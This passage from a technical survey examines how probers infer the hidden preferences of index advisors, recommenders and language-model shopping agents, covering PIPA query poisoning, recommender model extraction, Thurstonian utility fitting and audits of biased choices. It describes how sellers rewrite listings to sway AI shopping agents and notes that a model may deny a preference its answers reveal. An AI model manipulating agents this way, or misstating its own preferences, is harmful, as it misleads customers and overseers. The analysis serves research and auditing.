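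The damage an attack does is only a rough guide to whether probing found the advisor's real preferences. SWIRL's two rounds suggest that an attack can succeed even when the ranking is poor, and an attack based on a good ranking can still fail if the generator misses its targets. An auditor would care about the ranking itself, but the paper does not measure how closely it matches a true order.

The test of β comes closest. Zheng and colleagues calculated the share of each group's members that differed from the groups obtained with β set to zero. Both sets of groups come from the same method, so the comparison can show whether the ranking is stable but not whether it is correct. The plotted differences run from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. With groups of 4, 11 and 46 columns, two unrelated rankings would differ on average by 0.93, 0.82 and 0.25, which have a mean of 0.67. At the upper end, the agreement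 may therefore have been hardly better than chance. Some of the disagreement probably came from ordinary variation between runs, which the paper does not report separately.

A direct test would be easy with SWIRL, because it recommends indexes almost instantly. The experimenter could give it several thousand varied workloads, average the credit each column earns, and use the result as the reference order. A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau:

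τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. But most pairs of TPC-H columns involve low-ranked columns that do not matter to the attack. Counting how many of the true top four and true middle eleven columns the prober found would be more useful. A random ranking would get, on average, about 0.3 columns right in the top four and 2 in the middle eleven.

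The test would also need to allow for inconsistency in the advisors. Zhou and colleagues compared seventeen advisors and found that the learned ones did not perform consistently when the same queries arrived in a different order. Some of what a prober records as a preference may therefore depend on the order in which it submitted its queries. Submitting each workload several times, with its queries shuffled each time, would show how much.

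### What a prober could have guessed

Random columns are a weak baseline for PIPA, since a prober that had never seen the advisor would not choose at random. It would know the schema, have its own data, and be able to use its own database to estimate how much an index would help. A ranking from these sources could have been nearly as good as PIPA's, but Zheng and colleagues did not test one.

A prober can learn a lot from the schema alone. Before the poisoning, SWIRL's four recommendations in the TPC-H example were the part and supplier numbers in the order lines, the supplier number in the table of parts on offer, and the customer number in the orders table. All four are foreign keys, columns that refer to a row in another table, and queries often join tables on them. TPC-H has nine foreign keys among its 61 columns, so four columns picked at random would all be foreign keys only about once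 in 4,100 tries. A prober who started with the foreign keys of the three largest tables would have had six candidates, including all four of SWIRL's choices, before submitting any queries.

PIPA already uses some of this knowledge. Its top group is the best-ranked column and the columns linked to it by foreign keys, and those links come from the schema rather than the advisor.

Cost estimates could provide much of the rest. Zhou and colleagues tested how well the estimates from PostgreSQL, the database used in the PIPA experiments, separate useful index candidates from useless ones. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of selected candidates that are useful with the share of useful candidates that are selected, and has a maximum of 1. PostgreSQL scored 0.94 on TPC-H and 0.90 on TPC-DS when candidates with an impact above 5% counted as useful, and 0.82 and 0.63 when the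 threshold was 50%. The estimates are quite good at finding useful candidates but less good at picking out the best ones, especially on TPC-DS.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RIB* that such estimates can be wrong. The prober's data may also differ from the real users' data. Still, the prober already relies on its own cost comparisons to filter the hostile queries, so it could use them for a ranking with little extra effort.

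The missing baseline matters because every index advisor is designed to speed up queries. Columns that make good indexes will tend to rank high whichever advisor is probed, and PIPA's score adds to this by multiplying each recommendation by the improvement it brings. The ranking therefore reflects both general facts about the database and the preferences of one particular advisor, and only those preferences have to be learned by probing.

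Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. In the first, the prober would run a freely available heuristic advisor on the prober's own data, send it the same workloads, compute the same score, and use the resulting ranking to poison the learned advisor. If the damage was as great as PIPA's, the learned advisor's answers would have added nothing useful to the attack. The second experiment would swap rankings between advisors, for example by poisoning DQN with SWIRL's ranking. If the swapped rankings worked just as well, the probing had mainly found good columns, but if they worked much worse, it had found something specific to each advisor. This experiment would need no new probing, because Zheng and colleagues already had rankings for all the advisors.

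For now, it is reasonable to believe that a few rounds of probing give an attacker a useful ranking. It is much less certain that they reveal more about the advisor than a competent database administrator could guess from the schema.

### Later work

Independent tests would help settle this, but there don't appear to be any. *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (2026) reviews attacks on the learned components of databases and lists only two works on index advisors, PIPA and TRAP, both from 2024. TRAP comes from an overlapping team and involves no retraining, so it is not an independent replication of PIPA.

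Most of the newer research concerns learned index structures, which are easy to confuse with index advisors. A learned index structure replaces the B-tree with a model that predicts where a value is stored. Two papers on these structures cite PIPA. *Understanding Robustness Issues of Updatable Learned Indexes* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares the structures under difficult conditions. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) analyses attacks on the simple models inside them. The attacker in this research typically inserts harmful values into the data and does not need to infer any preferences.

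*Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (2026) tested attacks on ALEX, a structure that adapts as it runs. Poisoning the data once had little lasting effect, but an attacker who kept interacting with the system caused sustained slowdowns. PIPA also injects its queries only once, and most of its results measure the damage right after a single retraining. When Zheng and colleagues retrained the poisoned SWIRL on the normal workload, its saving in the TPC-H example recovered from 9.34% to 17.64%, close to the original 20.48%. An operator who regularly retrains on mostly ordinary queries might therefore undo much of the harm, unless the attacker keeps injecting harmful ones.

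Language models that recommend indexes are also untested in this respect. Wang and colleagues tried GPT-5 on Microsoft's database, noted problems with the robustness of its recommendations, and left them to future research. Repeating the original experiments would be a smaller project, since the PIPA code is public and Lu and colleagues report that their program ran in about six hours.

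## Probing recommenders and language-model advisors

An index advisor gives its prober recommended columns and a measurable saving, but most other advisors provide less information. A film site's recommender returns a ranked list of titles, with no measure of how good the advice was, and a language model choosing between two products returns only its choice. PIPA's score needs a reward, so it doesn't work with either kind of answer, and researchers have had to estimate preferences in other ways.

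### A set, a list or a choice

The table compares one answer from each of four kinds of probing, with sizes typical of the experiments. The last column counts the pairs of options that one answer ranks.

| Advisor | The prober submits | The advisor returns | Pairs put in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index advisor | A workload | 4 of 61 columns, and the cost saved | 228 |
| Recommender | A customer history | The top 100 of 3,416 films, in order | 336,550 |
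| Shopping agent | A page of 8 products | One purchase | 7 |
| Language model | Two options | One of them | 1 |

The ranked list orders by far the most pairs of films, because it sorts 100 films and places each above the 3,316 it leaves out. But these comparisons apply to a single customer history, and a fan of horror films would get a different list. To find out what the recommender favours in general, the prober has to submit many histories.

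Without a reward, the prober can't tell from the answers whether a preference is justified. But the estimate doesn't mix how much the advisor favours an option with how useful the option is, whereas PIPA's score does.

Probers also have more control over a language model than over an index advisor, which itself determines which columns appear together in an answer. They can choose which options the language model chooses between and change one feature of an option at random, so any shift in the choices beyond chance must come from that feature.

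### Copying a recommender from its lists

A sequential recommender predicts a customer's next choice from their earlier choices, in order. Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, copied such recommenders using only their ranked lists. The attack is model extraction, like Knockoff Nets, but the attacker has no ready-made collection of realistic queries and receives rankings instead of probabilities. The attacker does not know the training data or which items are popular, but in the main tests does know the target's model type.

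The attacker invents customer histories with the target's own help:

1. It picks a random item and submits it as a history of length one.
2. The recommender returns its top 100 items for that history.
3. The attacker picks one of the 100 at random, adds it to the history and submits the longer history.
4. It repeats this until the history reaches a set length, which was 200 items for films and 50 for video games and beauty products.

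The recommender suggested every item after the first, so the histories resemble those of real customers who follow recommendations. For comparison, Yue and colleagues also tried histories made entirely of random items.

The attacker then trains a substitute that gives every item a score. Let s_i be the substitute's score for the item that the target ranked in place i, and let n_i be its score for the i-th of k items drawn at random from the catalogue. The pairwise ranking loss is

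L = (1/(k − 1)) · Σ max(0, s_{i+1} − s_i + λ₁) + (1/k) · Σ max(0, n_i − s_i + λ₂),

where the first sum runs from 1 to k − 1 and the second from 1 to k. The first part penalises the substitute unless it scores each item above the next one on the target's list by at least the margin λ₁. The second part does the same for listed items against random ones, with the margin λ₂.

Suppose the target ranks films A, B and C in that order, and the substitute scores them 2.0, 2.5 and 0.5. With λ₁ = 0.5, the pair A and B has a loss of 2.5 − 2.0 + 0.5 = 1.0, because the substitute reverses their order. The pair B and C has zero loss, so the first part, averaged over the two pairs, is 0.5. If the three random films score 0, 1.0 and 0.2 and λ₂ = 1, only the last scores too close to its partner, with a loss of 0.2 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.7. The second part, averaged over the three films, is 0.23, and the total loss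 is 0.73. Training adjusts the substitute to reduce this loss over all the lists.

Yue and colleagues budgeted 5,000 histories for their main tests, but the attacker receives a new list after every item added to a history. For films, 5,000 histories of 200 items produce about a million lists, compared with 20 answers in PIPA's main experiments. If a service limited or charged for individual lists, the attack would therefore be much harder or more expensive than the stated budget suggests.

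### How closely the copies matched

Yue and colleagues measured success by comparing the two models' top recommendations. Agreement@10 is the share of the target's top ten that also appears in the substitute's top ten, and Agreement@1 is how often their first choices match. Averaged over three types of recommender and three datasets, Agreement@10 was 0.57 with the invented histories and 0.45 with random ones, while Agreement@1 was 0.48 with the invented histories and 0.32 with random ones. The models apparently ranked only 101 items for each test customer (the real next choice and 100 random others), so two unrelated rankings would have an Agreement@10 of about 0.10. The substitutes scored far higher, but their agreement with the target over the whole catalogue could be lower.

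A copy can recommend well without sharing the target's preferences, because many different rankings serve customers about equally well. In one test on films, the target's top ten included the customer's real next film 80.6% of the time. The top ten of a copy trained on random histories included it 79.4% of the time, but shared only 49% of the target's choices. Agreement between the two lists measures resemblance directly, which the PIPA experiments did not do.

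Copying was hardest where the target had little data on each item. The beauty data covered 54,542 products, and the average customer had bought nine. When Yue and colleagues repeatedly removed infrequent customers and products, the Agreement@10 for copies of one recommender, SASRec, rose from 0.65 to 0.79. A recommender trained on sparse data probably has less definite preferences to find. Allowing more queries improved the copies quickly at first and then hardly at all.

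The attacker didn't need to know the target's type. A substitute using the recurrent network NARM averaged an Agreement@10 of 0.60 across all the targets, while substitutes of the other two types averaged 0.55 and 0.47.

A prober can use the finished copy to score any item for any history without further queries, and average the scores over many histories to get a general preference ranking. Yue and colleagues used their copies for attacks, searching for items that would push a chosen product up the real recommender's list when added to a customer's history. On the video game data, this raised the product's average ranking score from 0.07 to 0.38, where 1 means the product is ranked first for every customer.

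### Turning ranks into values

The pairwise loss treats all neighbouring pairs alike, so a mistake between first and second place costs no more than one between 99th and 100th. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, give each place a value that falls steadily down the list:

v(j) = α^(j−1), with α between 0 and 1.

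A softmax turns these values into shares that add up to 1:

p(j) = exp(v(j)/τ) / Σ exp(v(i)/τ).

A softmax also converts the substitute's scores into shares q(j). The new loss term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(j)·log(p(j)/q(j)), which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. Training minimises a weighted average of this divergence and the old pairwise loss, which keeps neighbouring items in the right order.

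Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a list of three items with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The settings in their experiments, α = 0.97 and τ = 0.5, give much flatter shares of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31 for the same list. In a list of 100 items, the first gets about 6% more than the second and nearly seven times as much as the last.

The table shows Agreement@10, averaged over the same three types of recommender. The first two columns of results come from Yue and colleagues and the third from Zhang and colleagues.

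| Data | Random histories, pairwise loss | Invented histories, pairwise loss | Invented histories, combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Video games | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Beauty products | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The new loss seems to help, but its advantage is uncertain. In four of the nine comparisons, Zhang and colleagues report figures for the older method that are identical to those from 2021, although their target models performed slightly differently. The figures were probably copied instead of the method being run again. In a fifth comparison, three of the four figures are identical and the other is 0.607 instead of 0.667, which looks like a misprint and inflates the gain. Average Agreement@10 was 0.63 with the new loss and 0.60 with a more recent rival method that they also tested.

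The new values also contain no extra information from the recommender, because its lists don't show how strongly it prefers one item to the next. The method applies the same curve to every list, whether the top two items were almost tied or far apart. Zhang and colleagues justify the curve by the primacy effect, people's tendency to pay most attention to what comes first. However, flatter curves worked better, and raising α from 0.7 to 0.97 improved Agreement@1 by about 18% and Agreement@10 by about 10%. With α = 0.7, the value falls to 0.04 by tenth place, so the remaining 90 places count as practically equal. A more likely explanation than the primacy effect is that a flatter curve lets the substitute learn from more of the list.

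### Forced choices and a scale of utilities

Language models can answer questions about almost anything, so a prober can ask them to compare options that no recommender would list together. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times, because a model's answers can vary, and showed the outcomes in both orders.

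The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. To avoid asking about all of them, Mazeika and colleagues chose pairs adaptively. They began with a random selection in which every outcome appeared equally often, and estimated each outcome's utility from the answers. In each further round, they looked for pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They asked about a batch of these pairs, adding random ones if there weren't enough, and then estimated the utilities again. With the same number of questions, this gave more accurate results than choosing pairs at random. LUCB similarly concentrates on close comparisons, whereas PIPA concentrates on the bottom of the ranking.

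A smaller study can do without such a rule. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the same kind of model to 144 scenarios and tested each of the 10,296 possible pairs ten times, for a total of 102,960 calls.

Mazeika and colleagues estimate the utilities with a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927. It assumes that an outcome x has no fixed utility. Each time the question comes up, the utility is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the language model chooses the outcome with the higher draw. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, so the probability of choosing x over y is

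P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. A fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

Suppose outcomes A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root of the summed variances is 1 for every pair, so the model should choose A over B with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%, and B over C equally often. It should choose A over C with probability Φ(1), or 84%. A prober who has asked only about the first two pairs can predict the third. If the language model chooses A over C only half the time, no single scale of utilities with these variances fits its answers. Larger variances bring the choices closer to chance. With a variance of 2 for each outcome, the probability of choosing A over C falls to 69%.

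The utilities have no natural unit or zero point, because adding the same number to every mean, or doubling all the means and standard deviations, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. PIPA also assumes that its advisor has hidden weights, but it never uses them to predict an answer. The Thurstonian model does predict answers, so a prober can test it on pairs left out of the fitting.

Mazeika and colleagues did this and found that the predictions became more accurate as the language models grew larger. The larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, so no ranking can represent its preferences. Coin-flip answers would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but for the largest models the probability was below 1%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result does not depend on recent advances.

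Such consistency makes a ranking useful to a prober, but consistent preferences can still be undesirable. To compare quantities, Mazeika and colleagues described outcomes as N units of some good X and fitted the curve

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

for each good. Setting two curves equal shows how much of one good the model would trade for another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, roughly ten lives in the United States came out as equivalent to one in Japan. They point out that a model may deny such a preference if someone asks about it directly. The exchange rate follows from many separate answers, none of which states it, so it also depends on the fitted curves being accurate.

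### What sways a shopping agent

A general scale of utilities doesn't show which features of an option lead a model to choose it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah and colleagues, 2025) measures the influence of these features in a mock online shop. A language model acting as a shopping agent saw a screenshot of eight products of one kind, such as toilet paper or office lamps, and put one in the cart.

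Before each trial, a program changed the page at random. It shuffled the products' positions and multiplied each price by a factor that was usually between about 0.75 and 1.35. It also changed the number of reviews and moved ratings towards or away from five stars, so a product rated 4.5 could appear with anything from 4.1 to 4.9. It labelled one to four products "Sponsored" and another "Overall Pick", the shop's own endorsement, and added a warning to another that only a few were left. Because these changes were random, a product's real quality could not explain why the agent chose it more often when it carried a label.

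The analysis used a conditional logit model, a close relative of the Thurstonian one. It gives each product j on the page a utility U_j, the sum of a fixed appeal for that product and a weight times the value of each feature. The agent chooses product j with probability

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k), where the sum runs over all eight products.

This is a softmax over the utilities. As *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) explains, it gives the probability that product j comes out highest if each utility also has a random part with a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. The softmax is convenient for a page of eight products because the Thurstonian model has no comparably simple formula for more than two options.

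A weight β multiplies the odds of choosing a product by exp(β). For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label had a weight of 1.06, so it multiplied the odds by 2.89. If the agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, the label raises the odds from 0.111 to 0.321, and the probability to 24.3%.

The next table applies the same calculation to other changes, each time for a product that starts at 10%. Allouah and colleagues report the figures for "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and the rating, and the rest follow from their estimates.

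| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from second row to first | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Add "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Double the number of reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Raise the price by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Add "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add the low-stock warning | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

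All three agents preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products. They differed mainly in how much weight they gave each feature. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash responded most to the shop's endorsement. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 responded about as strongly to an extra tenth of a star. The low-stock warning had a statistically clear effect only on Gemini.

Position is the least defensible influence on the agents' choices because it has nothing to do with the product. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Position still mattered when the agents received a plain text list instead of a screenshot. Telling them to ignore position made no clear difference for Claude or GPT-4.1 and only weakened the effect for Gemini. Also telling them to prioritise price was more effective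 at changing the other weights. It made GPT-4.1 almost six times as sensitive to price and removed nearly all of the endorsement's effect.

Allouah and colleagues also express each feature as a price increase that would exactly cancel it. If a feature adds β to the utility and the logarithm of price has the weight β_price, the seller can multiply the price by

exp(−β / β_price).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label offsets a price increase of 92%, since exp(1.060/1.623) = 1.92. For Gemini, it offsets an increase of 138%. Both figures assume that the statistical model holds at prices the agents seldom saw. The random factors doubled the price in only about one in 100 listings, and raised it by 138% or more in about one in 500. The estimates for small price changes are more reliable.

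The weights can also go out of date quickly. During the study by Allouah and colleagues, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. The preview version slightly avoided the top row, while the final version favoured it. The most popular office lamp and toilet paper also changed, although the products were the same. When the researchers repeated the main experiment after about seven weeks, Claude and GPT-4.1 gave almost the same results as before, but Gemini's preference for the top row had grown. A prober therefore needs to record the exact model version and repeat the measurements after each update.

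### The price of a sentence

More recent audits confirm that shopping agents are easy to sway. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) found large, predictable shifts in the agents' decisions and call the agents "strongly biased choosers". In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) address a weakness in how such studies measure preference. If an agent chooses each of two options over a plain competitor nearly 100% of the time, the counts cannot show which of the two it favours more.

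Buecheler and colleagues address this by raising the price of the favoured option until the agent no longer prefers it. The agent sees two products with the same price, rating and specifications, but one carries an extra sentence, such as a claim that experts recommend it. They then raise that product's price in steps, up to 26%. The sentence's price equivalent is the smallest increase at which the agent chooses the product no more than half the time. Each product carries the sentence in half of the trials, and the product with the sentence comes first in half of them. Allouah and colleagues calculated their price equivalents from estimated weights, whereas Buecheler and colleagues observe the threshold directly whenever it lies within the tested range.

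The table gives some of their results for GPT-4o choosing headphones.

| Sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Best-selling model, with over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| A neutral statement of fact | about 100% | 2.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (the rival: one in ten returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

When prices are equal, the low-stock warning sways far more choices than the sentence about buyers who keep the product, but a very small price difference cancels its effect. The other sentence works less often, but when it does, only a large price difference cancels it, so the price test ranks it higher. Like a count of choices, PIPA's score doesn't measure how strongly an advisor prefers its choice. An index prober could adapt the price test by gradually making a favoured column less useful until the advisor stops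 recommending it.

Price equivalents are hard to compare between models because they divide the effect of a sentence by the model's sensitivity to price. The expert recommendation had a price equivalent of 19.8% for GPT-4o and only 1.6% for Claude Sonnet. Both usually preferred the recommended product at equal prices, but Claude reacted more sharply to price increases. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%. It kept choosing some favoured products at more than double the price, mostly because it was not very sensitive to price. The price equivalents of Allouah and colleagues are ratios of the same kind and need the same caution.

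The full audit covers 113,472 trials with seven models, but its reference model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026, given the change between two versions of Gemini.

### Answers that depend on the wording

All these methods treat an answer as evidence of a preference, but the answer may partly depend on how the question was phrased. Mazeika and colleagues checked this by repeating their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels, and in the middle of long software tasks. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the original ones for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

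Buecheler and colleagues found more variation. Across four phrasings of the same task, the price equivalents of the strongest sentences shifted by up to about 8 percentage points, and two of them swapped ranks. Twelve truthful rewrites of one product description gave values from 2.3% to 8.0%. For Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, the value of one sentence rose from 2.0% to 10.8% when the model received the products as structured data instead of ordinary text.

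The two sets of results are compatible. The 500 outcomes range from receiving ten dollars to an asteroid impact, and reasonable changes of wording are unlikely to reverse a comparison between outcomes that different. The overall correlation can stay high even if many neighbouring outcomes swap places. The audited products were nearly identical, so small effects of wording were easy to see. A prober can thus rely more on the broad order of a ranking than on the order of close neighbours. Asking each question in several wordings and reporting the spread would show which differences are large enough to trust.

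Sellers can exploit the same sensitivity. Allouah and colleagues recorded what a shopping agent bought over 200 shuffled pages and gave the sales figures to a second language model, which rewrote one product's title without inventing features. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but the best added 23.6 points. Each product's title was rewritten only once, and a seller who kept testing new titles could probably gain more.

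### Indifference or a habit of picking the first

The effect of option order is harder to interpret. When Mazeika and colleagues swapped two outcomes, the models sometimes gave the same letter again, and so chose the other outcome. In these cases, GPT-4o tended to repeat "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to repeat "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question allows only two answers. They count such a pair as a 50–50 choice, which makes the utility model much better at predicting other choices.

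Buecheler and colleagues warn that an agent that chooses each of two products half the time may not be indifferent between them. If the prober shows each product first equally often, an agent that always takes the first one will also choose each product half the time, and its answers will contain no information about the products.

Their price test can help decide between the two readings. If position only breaks ties, a small price difference should overcome it. It did for the models that reacted strongly to price, where first place was worth a price difference of at most 3.2%. First place was worth 14.0% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro and the small Llama-3.1-8B. Interpreting the position effect as indifference is therefore reasonable for some models and clearly wrong for others, at least in shopping tasks. Balancing the order stops position from favouring either option,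 but a prober should still report how often the answer changed with the order.

### Stated choices and actions

A model may also act against its stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this by asking open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire, and comparing the answers with the utilities they had estimated from forced choices. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. The estimated utilities therefore helped predict answers outside the forced-choice format, but they failed to predict a large share of them. The test also didn't measure actions, since the models only said what they would do.

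The shopping experiments come closer to real behaviour because the agent has to use the shop's purchase function, though it spends no money and serves no real customer. An agent that recognises the shop as a test may also choose differently than it would in a real purchase.

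## How much the answers can reveal

The advisor's preference ranking can change with the mix of tasks the advisor receives, even if the advisor stays the same. The prober has so far searched as if there were only one ranking.

### One advisor, several rankings

Suppose tasks come in two types, X and Y. Option A earns an average credit of 0.6 on type X and 0 on type Y, while option B earns 0.3 on X and 0.4 on Y. With equal numbers of X and Y, B leads by 0.35 to 0.30. With twice as many X as Y, A leads by 0.40 to 0.33. The two options tie when X makes up four sevenths of the tasks, or about 57%, and A leads above that share. Both rankings are correct, but each depends on the distribution of queries as well as on the advisor.

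Zheng and colleagues interpret PIPA's score K as a tendency to favour a column "regardless of the workloads". For any two columns, this is true only if the same one ranks higher on every kind of workload. Otherwise their order depends on the queries that IABART generates and on how often the sampling rule targets each column. An attacker needs the order under the real users' workload, which PIPA's prober cannot access. The attack still worked on benchmark workloads that the prober had no access to, so some of the order probably held for those workloads too. One likely reason is that columns such as foreign keys make good indexes for many kinds of query.

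A prober can separately score different kinds of query, such as joins and range filters. Anyone who knows how often users send each kind can then weight the scores to match. But each score is based on fewer answers.

Rankings built from comparisons also depend on which options are included. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) ranks options by their Borda score, the probability that an option beats another one picked at random. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 50% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. B's score is (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65 and A's is (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55, so B ranks higher although A usually beats it. If C is removed, A ranks first. This reversal cannot happen when a single scale of utilities, with the same variance for every option, explains all the choices.

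### Counting the information in an answer

A few short answers can reveal only a limited amount, even if the distribution of queries is settled. The 61 columns of TPC-H have 61! possible orders (61 × 60 × … × 1). The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 278, so the full order contains about 278 bits, as much as 278 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions could reveal. An answer names at most four of the 61 columns, which allows 559,737 possible answers, so each carries at most 19.1 bits. Dividing 278 by 19.1 gives 14.6, so a prober who sees only the recommendations needs at least 15 rounds to learn the full order, even without noise. The PIPA paper does not contain this calculation, which requires only the number of columns and the limit of four indexes.

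The same method works for the three groups that PIPA's attack uses, and for the larger benchmark.

| | TPC-H, 61 columns | TPC-DS, 429 columns |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one answer can carry | 19.1 bits | 30.4 bits |
| Full order | 278 bits, at least 15 rounds | 3,138 bits, at least 104 rounds |
| Top, middle and low groups | 56 bits, at least 3 rounds | 365 bits, at least 13 rounds |

PIPA's 20 rounds therefore cannot determine the full order on TPC-DS from recommendations alone, however well the prober chooses its queries. On TPC-H, two rounds were enough for a satisfactory attack on SWIRL, but they carried at most 38 bits, which is too few to determine the three groups without other knowledge.

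These numbers are minimums, and a real prober will usually need more. An answer carries its full 19.1 bits only if all possible answers were equally likely beforehand. If the prober was already 90% sure of the answer it gets, it learns just 0.15 bits. The 228 comparisons in a single answer are also less informative than they sound, because they all follow from the same four names. The prober also sees the reward, which adds at most 6.7 bits if it lies between 0 and 100% and is rounded to a whole percentage. That would lower the minimum for the full TPC-H order to 11 rounds, although much of this information concerns the queries rather than the advisor.

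The count also assumes that any order is possible. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) applies the same reasoning to yes-or-no comparisons when the possible orders are restricted. If the options are points in d dimensions, ranked by their distance from an unknown point, the number of possible rankings of n options grows only as n^(2d). With 61 options and two dimensions, that is about 24 bits instead of 278, ignoring constant factors. If an index advisor's preferences depended mainly on two known features, such as the size of a column's table and the number of distinct values, a prober could in principle learn the order from very few answers. But even in two dimensions, the worst case can require at least n − 1 comparisons, because for some arrangements of the points, no question splits the remaining possibilities evenly.

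### What noise costs

Near-ties in average credit take many tries to separate, and the same is true of comparisons whose outcomes vary. If an advisor chooses option 1 over option 2 with probability M, and M is above ½, then after Q independent comparisons the chance that option 1 has not won a majority is at most

exp(−2Q·(M − ½)²).

To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to make

Q = ln(1/δ) / (2·(M − ½)²)

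comparisons. With δ = 5%, that is 150 comparisons if M is 0.6, and 600 if M is 0.55. Heckel and colleagues use this case to explain their results, but their last step replaces M − ½ with the gap between the two Borda scores, which is twice as large. Their printed number is therefore four times too small, although its dependence on the square of the gap is right.

Their algorithm for many options works by elimination. The user first decides how many options belong in each group, such as the top 4, the next 11 and the remaining 46. In every round, the algorithm compares each unplaced option with a random opponent and updates its score. Each score has a confidence interval, which narrows as comparisons accumulate. Once an option's score is clearly on the right side of the borders around one group, the algorithm places the option there and stops testing it. Apart from logarithmic factors, the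 total number of comparisons is proportional to

Σ 1/Δ_i²,

where Δ_i is the gap between option i's score and the nearest score in another group. Heckel and colleagues also prove that no method that works reliably across such problems can do much better. The proof assumes independent outcomes and probabilities that stay well away from 0 and 1.

For 61 options in groups of 4, 11 and 46, with scores evenly spaced d apart, the sum is about 6/d². A method that tests every option equally often needs about 61/d², because it gives each option as many comparisons as the hardest ones require. The adaptive method needs around 90% fewer comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, because many options are far from any border and need few comparisons. This is another reason to concentrate PIPA's later queries near its two cutoffs.

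A player who tolerates some mistakes needs even fewer comparisons. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2018) studies a player who wants the top k options but accepts up to h wrong ones. The algorithm looks for k − h options that clearly belong at the top and n − k − h that clearly don't, then fills the remaining places arbitrarily. It doesn't have to decide which of the options nearest the cutoff belong at the top, and for typical scores this cuts the number of comparisons by a factor proportional to h. This approach suits PIPA's lower cutoff better than its upper one, where mistakes do more damage.

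Adaptive methods do not always have these promised benefits when comparisons are few. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compared the 2016 algorithm with simply counting wins, using 8 to 256 comparisons on two datasets and treating scores from 4,096 comparisons as the truth. The two methods were almost equally accurate, but the adaptive one left many pairs unresolved and was harder to run in parallel. Heckel and colleagues had found that the confidence intervals in their theory were wider than necessary.

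They also tested whether it helps to assume a particular formula for the choices, such as a Thurstonian model. The assumption reduces the number of noisy comparisons required by at most a logarithmic factor. But when the researchers replaced some of the choice probabilities with random numbers, two algorithms designed for such formulas failed much more often, while the elimination method kept working.

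The formula can help a lot when answers are nearly certain, because ranking then becomes ordinary sorting and the number of comparisons grows like n·log n instead of n²·log n. Some advisors may be close to this case. If a trained one-off advisor always returns the same indexes for the same workload, all the noise comes from differences between workloads, and the prober learns nothing by resubmitting the same one.

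### Different models with the same answers

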